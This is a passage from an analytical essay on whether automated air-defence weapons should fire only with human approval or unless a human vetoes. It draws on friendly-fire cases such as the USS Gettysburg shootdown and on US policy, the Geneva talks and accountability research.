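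Approval can also fail because people misunderstand what they are approving. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes an operator on a US warship who asked permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. A weapons coordinator relayed the request to the tactical action officer and passed back the officer's approval. The sailors at the launcher took "arm and tune" to mean arming the missiles for a real engagement. One of them asked, "Is this the real thing?" The operator said it was, without checking with the coordinator or the tactical action officer.

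If the officer did not intend a real engagement, as the word "mishap" implies, then like the Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready, he gave an order without realising what it would lead to. The sailor's question was a good safeguard, but he put it to the operator who had passed on the order, so the answer added no independent information.

### Automatic modes at sea

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks objects around a ship and controls its weapons. Aegis crews can delegate some firing decisions to the system in advance by setting rules, which the US Navy calls doctrine. A rule specifies features such as the speed, height and heading of tracks that the system may engage. The captain decides whether to activate it. Under the most automatic settings, the system fires at a matching track without further approval unless the crew holds fire or switches the rule off.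 Under less automatic settings, the computer prepares the engagement and a person releases the missile. A captain who activates a rule is working in what Wood calls the policy loop, and may activate it hours before a track matches it.

Aegis can also veto its crew's decision to fire, as Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any missile launch, the ship automatically sends an electronic challenge to the target. It will not fire if it receives a valid reply in Mode 5, an encrypted code that only friendly units can use, so the veto works only if the reply gets through.

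Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Once the crew sets it to automatic, it searches for fast objects approaching the ship, selects one and fires. The crew can stop it by ordering it to hold fire or by taking it out of automatic mode, but they have little time, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds.

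*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, cites Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as weapons built for situations where human oversight is impossible or impractical. It treats the difference between on the loop and out of the loop as one of degree, since a commander who turns on an automatic sentry gun can also turn it off. For these weapons, the decision to enable automatic fire usually matters more than the veto. A sailor who does nothing for five seconds while Phalanx fires has played almost no causal role. If that sailor feels less accountable, that is a fairly accurate response to having no real control.

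A veto may also come too late to prevent harm. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the US frigate Jarrett was in automatic mode when it fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy. Four rounds hit the Missouri. To prevent this, an operator would have had to recognise the chaff and notice a friendly ship in the line of fire before the gun fired. A later veto could only have shortened the burst.

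### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two people in the first aircraft ejected just before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen.

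The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Press accounts of it do not name the Aegis mode, but they refer throughout to the captain's "decision to engage". Business Insider reports that the ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Both details suggest that the missiles needed approval.

Investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is close to a finding of automation bias. The captain's freedom to withhold approval did not prevent him or his crew from accepting a false track.

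The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes weeks of intermittent faults in the ship's IFF equipment and repeated losses of Link 16, the data link through which aircraft report their positions. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF system was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. By then, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The two approaching jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

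Eyer writes that the strike group was under an air-attack warning that night, and that ships in this situation must destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". If so, the ship had two opposing defaults. No missile was launched unless someone approved the shot, but a track counted as a target unless someone could show that it was friendly. A failure in the IFF system therefore pushed the crew towards approving a shot.

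The same fault could disable the computer's veto. Eyer says that software errors were delaying some Mode 5 replies inside the ship's computers, so Aegis might never have registered a reply that would have blocked the launch. People who trust an automatic safeguard may also approve more readily because they expect it to catch their mistakes, though nothing in the accounts shows that the captain reasoned this way. One Navy officer later told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

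### The veto that nobody used

The cruiser's captain had to approve each of these shots, and officers on the carrier could veto them. The veto came from what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinate commanders act on their own judgement but the strike group's commander or his battle watch captain can overrule them.

The carrier's staff got their first clear warning at 11.25 p.m. GMT on 21 December, when the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what people had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain did not order the cruiser to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. But Gettysburg launched both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26, so the staff had about a minute at most to veto the second shot, and an order after that could not have prevented either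 launch.

Investigators nevertheless concluded that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They wrote that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. This judgement makes sense mainly for the period before the first launch, when people could still have corrected the track's label.

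Eyer describes three people who had evidence that the jet was friendly. One operator on the cruiser had received a valid IFF reply from it before the helicopter landing, but did not stop the engagement when the jet reappeared as a missile. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for the others to take notice. These details are uncertain because Eyer relied on people with partial knowledge and wrote before the Navy released its report, but The War Zone's account of the investigation confirms that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

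This gives only limited support to premise 1, that a veto-holder usually says nothing. The battle watch captain gave no order, but at least two of the people in Eyer's account tried to pass on what they knew. The others may have stayed silent because they felt little responsibility, perhaps expecting someone else to speak. They may equally have been confused or reluctant to challenge a captain during an attack. The Navy's summary, US Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up to correct a colleague. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

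### Who answered for it

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain who approved the shots and less on those who could have vetoed them, as omission bias would predict. But the captain also had the most control over his ship, and naval tradition holds captains responsible for whatever their ships do, so investigators might have blamed him just as heavily if Aegis had fired by default.

The consequences for the captain, Justin Hodges, are unclear. Air Force Times says he was relieved of his post in January 2025. But in the Navy a new captain "relieves" the old one at any routine handover, and US Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) presents the event as one. Hodges had been in command for almost two years, since February 2023. Officials said they had taken accountability actions across all the operators involved but withheld the details.

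The press accounts describe what Hodges knew and decided, but not how responsible he felt. The clearest acceptance of responsibility comes from Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, who wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. He wrote this in his official endorsement of the report, so it may reflect the duties of his rank as much as a personal feeling. Investigators found that some aviators had described the shootdown publicly because they were upset by an apparent lack of accountability.

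The Vincennes investigation did not fault the captain, even though the equipment worked and the crew misread it. On Gettysburg, the equipment failed, but investigators held that the captain could have understood the failures and allowed for them. One might expect the opposite verdicts if people readily blamed the machine. However, the cases differ in too many other ways to test this. The dead on flight 655 were foreign civilians, while Gettysburg endangered the Navy's own aviators, and the investigations were 36 years apart.

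### A German warship and a Kuwaiti pilot

In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at a US MQ-9 Reaper drone. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, but does not say whether the ship was in an automatic mode. Because the drone survived, a count of aircraft lost would not include this mistake.

In a more serious case, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters in early March 2026, as Iran retaliated for US strikes. All six crew members survived. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the initial findings, that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 launched three missiles at the jets. US Central Command, however, attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries on the ground.

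If that report is right, a person fired from a cockpit, and the case is not evidence about automatic air defence. Kuwaiti forces were already tense because an Iranian drone had just penetrated their defences and killed six US soldiers. Kuwait accepted responsibility for the loss, while Central Command said the incident was under investigation. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that figures compiled for the US Congress still listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses in September, but that classification does not explain why the pilot fired.

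### Comparing the cases

The table covers the cases in which someone fired on aircraft by mistake, with the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 in one row.

| Case | Default action | Time available | Error | Finding of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Hold fire | Less than seven minutes | Crew took a climbing airliner for a diving warplane | None against the captain or crew |
| Patriot, 2003 | Disputed for the Tornado; fire for the F/A-18 once a launcher was ready | About a minute or under ten seconds for the Tornado; seconds for the F/A-18 | Crews accepted false missile tracks | No negligence over the Tornado; a proposed reprimand over the F/A-18, but no disciplinary action |
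| German warship, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Ship fired at a friendly drone | Not stated |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Probably hold fire, with a veto for senior officers | Not stated for the captain; about a minute to veto the second shot | Crew took returning jets for cruise missiles | Captain mainly at fault; others also criticised |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Hold fire, if a pilot launched the missiles | Not stated | Kuwaiti forces fired on friendly jets | Kuwait accepted responsibility |

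None of these cases is a clear example of a weapon firing by default while an operator who knew about the veto chose not to use it. The Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 comes closest, but the director who released the missiles did not realise that the weapon was about to fire. The table therefore supports the conclusion that approval can fail badly, but it includes no comparable failures under a veto, so it cannot be used to judge whether approval is better.

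The Vincennes crew took unanswered radio calls as a sign of hostility, the crew that shot down the Tornado did the same with a missing IFF reply, and Gettysburg's crew treated jets without working identification as threats. In each case the people approving a shot mistakenly counted a lack of information as evidence against the target. If they would do the same with a veto, changing the weapon's default would not correct the error. The change could make the error worse, because someone would then have to act on a missing reply to stop the shot.

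### What nobody has counted

The cases are few, and people know about them because something went wrong. To compare the two modes, researchers would need to know how many shots each had produced, because the same accidents could favour either one. Suppose approval led to four wrong shots and automatic fire to one. If crews approved 400 shots and automatic systems fired 10, the error rates would be 1 in 100 under approval and 1 in 10 under automatic fire. If crews approved 40 and automatic systems fired 1,000, the rates would be 1 in 10 under approval and 1 in 1,000 under automatic fire.

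Air Force Times cites a chart showing that Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft in the Red Sea more than 200 times by the time of the shootdown. More than 30 US warships took part in the campaign. Neither figure shows how many shots the ships fired automatically or how often friendly aircraft came within range.

Correct decisions not to fire are even harder to count, because when an operator rightly vetoes a shot, the aircraft lands and there is usually no inquiry. The decision by Gettysburg's crew not to fire at a third jet became public only because investigators were examining the other two.

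Commanders also choose modes to suit the threat, which would distort a comparison even if the counts were complete. They have most reason to use automatic fire against fast missiles and heavy raids, when crews cannot approve every shot, and to require approval when airliners and friendly aircraft are nearby. More mistaken shootdowns may therefore happen under approval simply because crews use it where there are more aircraft to hit by mistake.

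The targets also make it hard to draw conclusions about a moral buffer. Phalanx mostly engages incoming munitions, and Gettysburg's crew, like the Patriot crews, believed they were doing the same, so they expected no deaths to distance themselves from. Of the crews whose beliefs are on record here, only the one on Vincennes thought the target had people aboard. That ship fired under approval, so there is no crew with a veto and the same belief to compare it with.

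## Rules and designs meant to keep the operator answerable

The shootdowns do not allow a fair comparison of approval and veto, but armies must still decide when a weapon may fire by default and who will answer for it. Governments, campaigners and researchers have proposed restricting veto modes, holding operators more firmly to account, redesigning the interface, and placing the decision with the commander who enables automatic fire. Each proposal addresses a different part of the argument that a veto weakens responsibility, and each can fail even if that part is true.

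### Restricting the veto

If a veto operator usually lets an attack proceed by doing nothing (premise 1), the most direct remedy is to require the operator to act before it can begin. The British campaign group Article 36 proposed this in a 2013 memorandum to diplomats discussing autonomous weapons. Under the standard it called "meaningful human control", it asked that a human take a positive action to initiate an attack, with adequate information about the target and its surroundings, and that the people responsible be accountable for the outcome. Many governments and scholars have since adopted the phrase, but they disagree about how well a human must understand a weapon and how much power over it the human must keep.

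Whether the demand for a positive action rules out control by veto depends on what counts as an attack. If a whole day's firing is one attack, a commander meets the demand by switching a battery to automatic mode at dawn. If every launch is a separate attack, an operator has to approve each one. Article 36 has pressed for control over individual attacks, which favours the narrower reading. Even then, an operator who approves by reflex would meet the demand for an action, though perhaps not the demand for adequate information.

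Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that, by default, a human must choose every target, either unaided or from several suggested by software. States could agree on a list of exceptions for particular kinds of weapons and uses. Weapons that select a single target for a human to approve would need an exception, as would weapons that fire unless a human vetoes the shot.

The exceptions would be if-then rules about what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. Under the sample rule, a human may supervise a weapon and override its choices if the weapon only defends against objects and operates in a "sufficiently structured" setting. The rules would allow single-target approval when planners had already chosen the target and the operator only had to confirm that nothing important had changed. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm makes a weapon harder to predict, so it would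 count in favour of more human control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme would by default require a human to choose the targets, even for a new weapon outside those bans, until states agreed on an exception. This default matters most for weapons nobody has thought of yet.

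For air defence, the main difficulty is that the exception letting weapons fire by default at objects, but not at people, protects people only if the software classifies objects correctly. In 2003 the Patriot batteries were defending against missiles, so their automatic mode would probably have met the first condition of the sample rule, but the software labelled a crewed aircraft as a missile.

The condition about the setting would therefore matter most. Airspace with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile should not meet it, though an army under attack might judge otherwise. Amoroso and Tamburrini, discussing another of their exceptions, give the high seas as an example of a fully structured setting, provided that no civilians are present. But the crew of the Gettysburg were at sea, far from any city, when they fired on two of their own side's jets. A useful rule would have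 to refer to the expected number of friendly and civilian aircraft, and stop applying when that number rose.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also justify their restrictions by claiming that automation bias gets worse when people can only override decisions that a machine has already made. The evidence is less settled than they suggest. In the fault-management experiment by Lorenz and others, the people with a veto checked the machine's diagnoses more, although differences in time pressure and workload may explain that. The argument from error rates is firmer, because strict approval prevents wrong shots and has little downside when a large share of the software's recommendations are mistakes.

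Britain has already restricted a weapon in this way. An early version of its Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, within an area the user had marked out. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. Brimstone attacks ground targets, where a delay seldom endangers the people firing. The same lesson is harder to apply to a ship that a missile will hit in seconds.

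### What American policy allows

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is more permissive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons select targets themselves, but an operator monitors the weapons and can halt an engagement. Fully autonomous weapons need no further intervention after someone activates them.

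The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it by hand. US officials have deliberately left the meaning of "appropriate" flexible.

The directive permits operator-supervised weapons to defend occupied bases and vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, as long as the weapons do not select humans as targets. It exempts this use from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding. American policy thus accepts a veto as an adequate safeguard for close defence, but it sets no minimum time for the operator to use it. The same category therefore includes a gun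 whose operator has two seconds to intervene and a battery whose crew has a minute.

The table compares these positions with that of Sharkey, who rejects the veto and single-target approval alike.

| Position | Software picks one target and a human approves | Weapon fires unless a human vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Acceptable only with adequate information and accountability | Unacceptable, unless switching on the weapon counts as initiating the attack |
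| Sharkey | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Only under an agreed exception | Only under an agreed exception, for defence against objects |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed as semi-autonomous | Allowed for close defence; other uses need senior review |

The directive's categories can be hard to apply to weapons in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision to engage or abort. The drone therefore runs under management by consent, though it may be able to run under management by exception. An army that restricts management by exception only through operating procedures can easily lift the restriction,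 perhaps during a raid and without new training.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of autonomy should cover both the weapon and the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Regulators who look only at the launcher could miss the difference between a battery whose officer identifies tracks by hand and one whose software identifies them automatically.

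The directive was last updated in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and public reports up to late November do not show that the department has issued it.

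Military doctrine has moved towards management by exception. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but, according to the report, does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that the department ensures a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the chapter describes a possible future, but it describes a smaller human role than the official's response suggests.

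### The talks in Geneva

An international limit on veto modes would most likely come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Before their review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports.

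The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument over the next two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one.

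The dispute was partly about wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

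No treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons restricts veto modes, and none is likely before 2028. The laws of war still apply to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme would be especially hard to pass in this forum. Its default would bind every state immediately, but each exception would need international agreement. A country that relies on automatic air defence would therefore have to secure its exception before it could accept the default.

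### Holding operators to account

The case for stricter accountability assumes that people who feel less answerable check less before using lethal force. If so, reminding operators that they will have to explain themselves should make them check more, whether the weapon waits for their approval or fires unless they veto it.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They told some participants that they would have to justify their performance, either overall or in one respect. Those accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for reaction time or for a separate tracking task did not have the same benefit.

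The difference matters for air defence because an army can easily hold crews accountable for speed instead of accuracy. After 1991, Patriot units trained crews to react quickly and engage early. An operator who expects to answer for reacting slowly has a reason to skip the check that might identify a friendly aircraft. The experiment suggests that a commander who wants operators to check more carefully should hold them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

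The experiment is a limited guide to military operators because its participants were students. The earlier study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues found no significant benefit from imposed accountability. Professionals may already expect to answer for their mistakes, so a reminder would add little. The students could also have found the aid's errors by checking their instruments. Air-defence operators often have only a display produced by the same software, and they have ten seconds to question it.

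In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human, even though that person had limited control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a collision to protect the driver. When the operator takes the blame, this protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

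One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Many accounts nevertheless blamed the accident on operator error. The operators of an air-defence battery can be in the same position when the symbol on the screen is wrong and they have no independent way to check it.

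The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot director in 2003 came close to making him a moral crumple zone, since it was for failing to abort the interceptors within seconds. But Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. If a crew had a minute, a working data link and plain signs that the track was friendly, blaming them may be fair. To tell whether an operator was careless or a scapegoat, an inquiry must first establish what they could have known and done.

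Amoroso and Tamburrini want the human to serve as an "accountability attractor", someone whom a court could justly hold responsible if the weapon broke the law. A human who lacks the means to prevent the harm becomes a crumple zone instead. They try to avoid this by also giving that person the job of stopping the weapon's errors, and by demanding displays and training that make the job possible. An army could adopt the accountability but postpone the displays and training, which cost far more.

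Observers may be quick to blame a person who fails to use a veto. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020), participants judged stories in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One drove while the other watched and could override. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When the one driving made a mistake and the other failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

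A person who watches an automated car and fails to override it is in much the same position as an operator who leaves a veto unused. An operator who thinks "the machine decided" (premise 3) may therefore find that outsiders disagree. Manufacturers and armies thus also have a questionable reason to keep a human on the loop, because having a person with a veto may reduce the blame on a faulty machine even if that person could never have used the veto in time.

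The study is weaker evidence of how operators themselves feel, because participants read about other people, who were driving on a public road rather than defending themselves against an attack. An operator who expects this kind of blame might check more carefully or learn to prefer whichever error attracts less of it.

### Changing the interface

Designers can try to make operators feel more accountable at the console. The table first lists measures that researchers have tested for an effect on felt responsibility or the sense of agency, then measures with no such test in the evidence reviewed here.

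| Measure | Premise it addresses | Evidence of an effect on feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Give the operator more than one real option | 2 and 3 | Faas and colleagues found higher felt responsibility with two or more selectable actions than with one |
| Leave earlier steps, such as choosing a response, to the operator | 1 and 3 | Berberian and colleagues found a stronger sense of agency |
| Lengthen the veto window | 4 | Untested |
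| Require a stated reason | 3 and 4 | Untested in this form; accountability reduced errors in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues |
| Name the responsible person on the display | 2 and 3 | Untested |
| Use an order that can only mean "fire" | 1 | Untested |

Even the tested measures have only weak evidence behind them, because neither study included a veto or a risk to anyone's life. Giving an air-defence operator a further option, such as "hold and ask headquarters", might still be worth trying, but it would help only if headquarters could answer in time. Otherwise it would be another pseudo-choice, like rejecting every action in the drone study.

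Lengthening the veto window by ten seconds against a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second could mean detecting the missile 10 kilometres farther out or intercepting it 10 kilometres closer. A designer could also start the countdown earlier, when the radar has less data and the label is more likely to be wrong.

Giving the operator more time reduces wrong shots, but only up to a limit set by how well the operator recognises mistakes. The worked example of a hundred tracks contains 10 mistakes. If the operator examines a share *e* of the tracks and recognises a share *r* of the mistakes among them, the number of wrong shots under a veto is 10 × (1 − *e* × *r*). With the original operator's values of 0.6 for *e* and 0.5 for *r*, there are 7 wrong shots. If more time raises *e* to 0.9, wrong shots fall to 5.5. If a better display raises *r* to 0.8 with no extra time, they fall to 5.2. Doing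 both reduces them to 2.8. If the operator can recognise only half the mistakes, more time alone cannot reduce wrong shots below 5.

Better information can therefore help the operator as much as more time to decide, without delaying the interception. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask that operators be able to understand what data the machine is using and why it proposed a target. Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, a useful explanation would have shown that the system had already counted the missing IFF reply towards classifying the aircraft as a missile. However, an explanation can also mislead operators by making a wrong classification more convincing.

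Requiring a stated reason would make the operator look for evidence beyond the label. Before approving a shot, for instance, an operator might have to select "speed and height match" or "no reply on two frequencies". But when the operator's role is to veto shots, requiring a reason only for stopping one discourages vetoes by adding work. If the operator also has to give a reason for letting the shot proceed, and the weapon waits for it, the system has become management by consent.

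Giving a reason can also become a formality, like the instrument logs Bainbridge describes, if the operator selects the same one every time. An army could discourage this by occasionally presenting a false track during training and asking the operator to defend the reason given. Another danger is that an operator can select a reason sincerely and still be wrong, as the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery could have done with "no reply".

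Naming the responsible person on every console would address uncertainty about whose job it is to intervene. During the Gettysburg shootdown, a display showing that one officer held the veto might have led that officer to act sooner, but it might also have led the others to keep quiet because they could see that the decision was someone else's.

Researchers could test such a display by counting how many tracks the operator examines and how many planted mistakes the operator stops. Questionnaires alone would not be enough, because an operator whose name is on the screen may give the expected answers but behave exactly as before.

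Of these measures, making the order to fire unmistakable has the clearest practical case, although its effect on whether operators feel answerable is unknown. Misunderstood orders contributed to both the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 and the Navy's "arm and tune" mishap. A separate step for agreeing to fire, such as Patriot's Weapon Safe control, ensures that someone knows a decision is under way. A person must know this to feel answerable for the decision. A clearly understood order can still be wrong, as it was when the captain of the Vincennes knew exactly what he was authorising but was mistaken about the target.

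### The commander who enables the mode

If an operator cannot judge every track in a raid, the earlier decision to allow automatic fire may be the one that matters. Placing responsibility there answers premise 1, because allowing automatic fire is an action even if the operator then stays silent. The Dutch government takes a similar view of weapons in general, holding that commanders can exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack.

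American policy puts duties on both the commander and the operator. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that those who authorise, direct or operate weapons covered by the directive must use appropriate care and follow the laws of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The operator therefore still has a duty to intervene after a commander enables automatic mode, and the commander remains answerable for enabling it carelessly even if an operator is present.

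To exercise that care, a commander would need to know how often the software makes mistakes, what aircraft to expect and how long the mode will stay on. Suppose 500 friendly flights an hour pass within range, and the software mistakes 1 in 10,000 for a missile. If no one vetoes anything, automatic fire produces an average of 0.05 wrong shots in one hour and one wrong shot in 20 hours. The commander may have accepted the risk for a one-hour raid without considering the risk of leaving the mode on for 20 hours.

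A time limit on automatic fire would bring the risk closer to the one the commander accepted. Directive 3000.09 requires systems to complete engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend, or to end the engagement or ask for more input. A designer could apply the same idea to the automatic mode, so that it lapsed after an hour unless the commander renewed it. If the commander did nothing, the system would return to management by consent. However, the mode might lapse just as a second raid arrived.

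Amoroso and Tamburrini object that planning gives enough control only when the targets are known in advance and little is likely to change. Air defence rarely meets that condition, because the crew does not know what will appear on the radar. Amoroso and Tamburrini also discuss a test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a person controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. By this test, a commander who enables automatic fire may control whether the battery engages missiles. The commander controls the level of risk, but not whether the battery hits a particular friendly jet, because that depends on a rare error that would not occur in most similar situations.

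An example in Just Security shows how an attack can differ from what the commander ordered, even when the order names a specific target. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks and attack them in a way that breaks the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility.

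The legal doctrine of command responsibility holds commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. It was not made for mistaken fire by automated weapons. A battery's software cannot commit a crime, and a crew that honestly mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile has normally not committed one either. An army can still discipline a commander for recklessly enabling automatic fire, but it would have to write the commander's duty into its own rules, in enough detail that the commander knows what to check.

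Moving responsibility up to the commander could also strengthen the operator's moral buffer. Unlike a computer, a commander can promise to take responsibility, as the authority did in the obedience experiments. An operator who hears that the commander answers for everything the battery does in automatic mode has a better excuse for not checking than one who relies only on the software. The commander may also feel little responsibility, if the ghost experiment by Didion and colleagues is any guide.

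The commander's and operator's duties therefore have to be distinct. The commander can answer for the choice of mode, its limits and the crew's training, while the operator can answer for how they responded to any evidence that reached the console in time to act on it. This division is fair only if the army records what the display showed and how long the operator had, since otherwise an inquiry could not tell which of the two had failed.

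### Blame without control

Accountability improves decisions most easily when operators have spare time or unused evidence. In the example of the hundred tracks, the operator leaves 40 unexamined. If the cause is inattention, knowing that a wrong shot will have to be explained may lead the operator to examine some of them. This knowledge cannot raise the share examined if the operator is already working as fast as possible, and it does not help the operator recognise mistakes that are hard to see.

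It may still change what the operator does. Suppose an operator who fears blame for hitting a friendly aircraft vetoes half of the 40 unexamined tracks at random. That stops 2 wrong shots and lets 18 real threats through, the same nine-to-one ratio that strict approval produces. Wrong shots fall from 7 to 5, but only because the operator is firing less. If the army blames operators mainly for missed threats, the operator may instead hesitate to make the three correct vetoes, and wrong shots could rise from 7 towards 10.

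Putting an operator's name on the display or threatening a reprimand gives the operator no more information about the tracks. These measures are cheaper and quicker than repairing a data link, narrowing the software's criteria or training crews on false tracks, so an army under pressure after a shootdown may well try them first. At the next inquiry, investigators would then have a named officer and a log of an unused veto, although that officer had no better chance of recognising the aircraft than the last one did.
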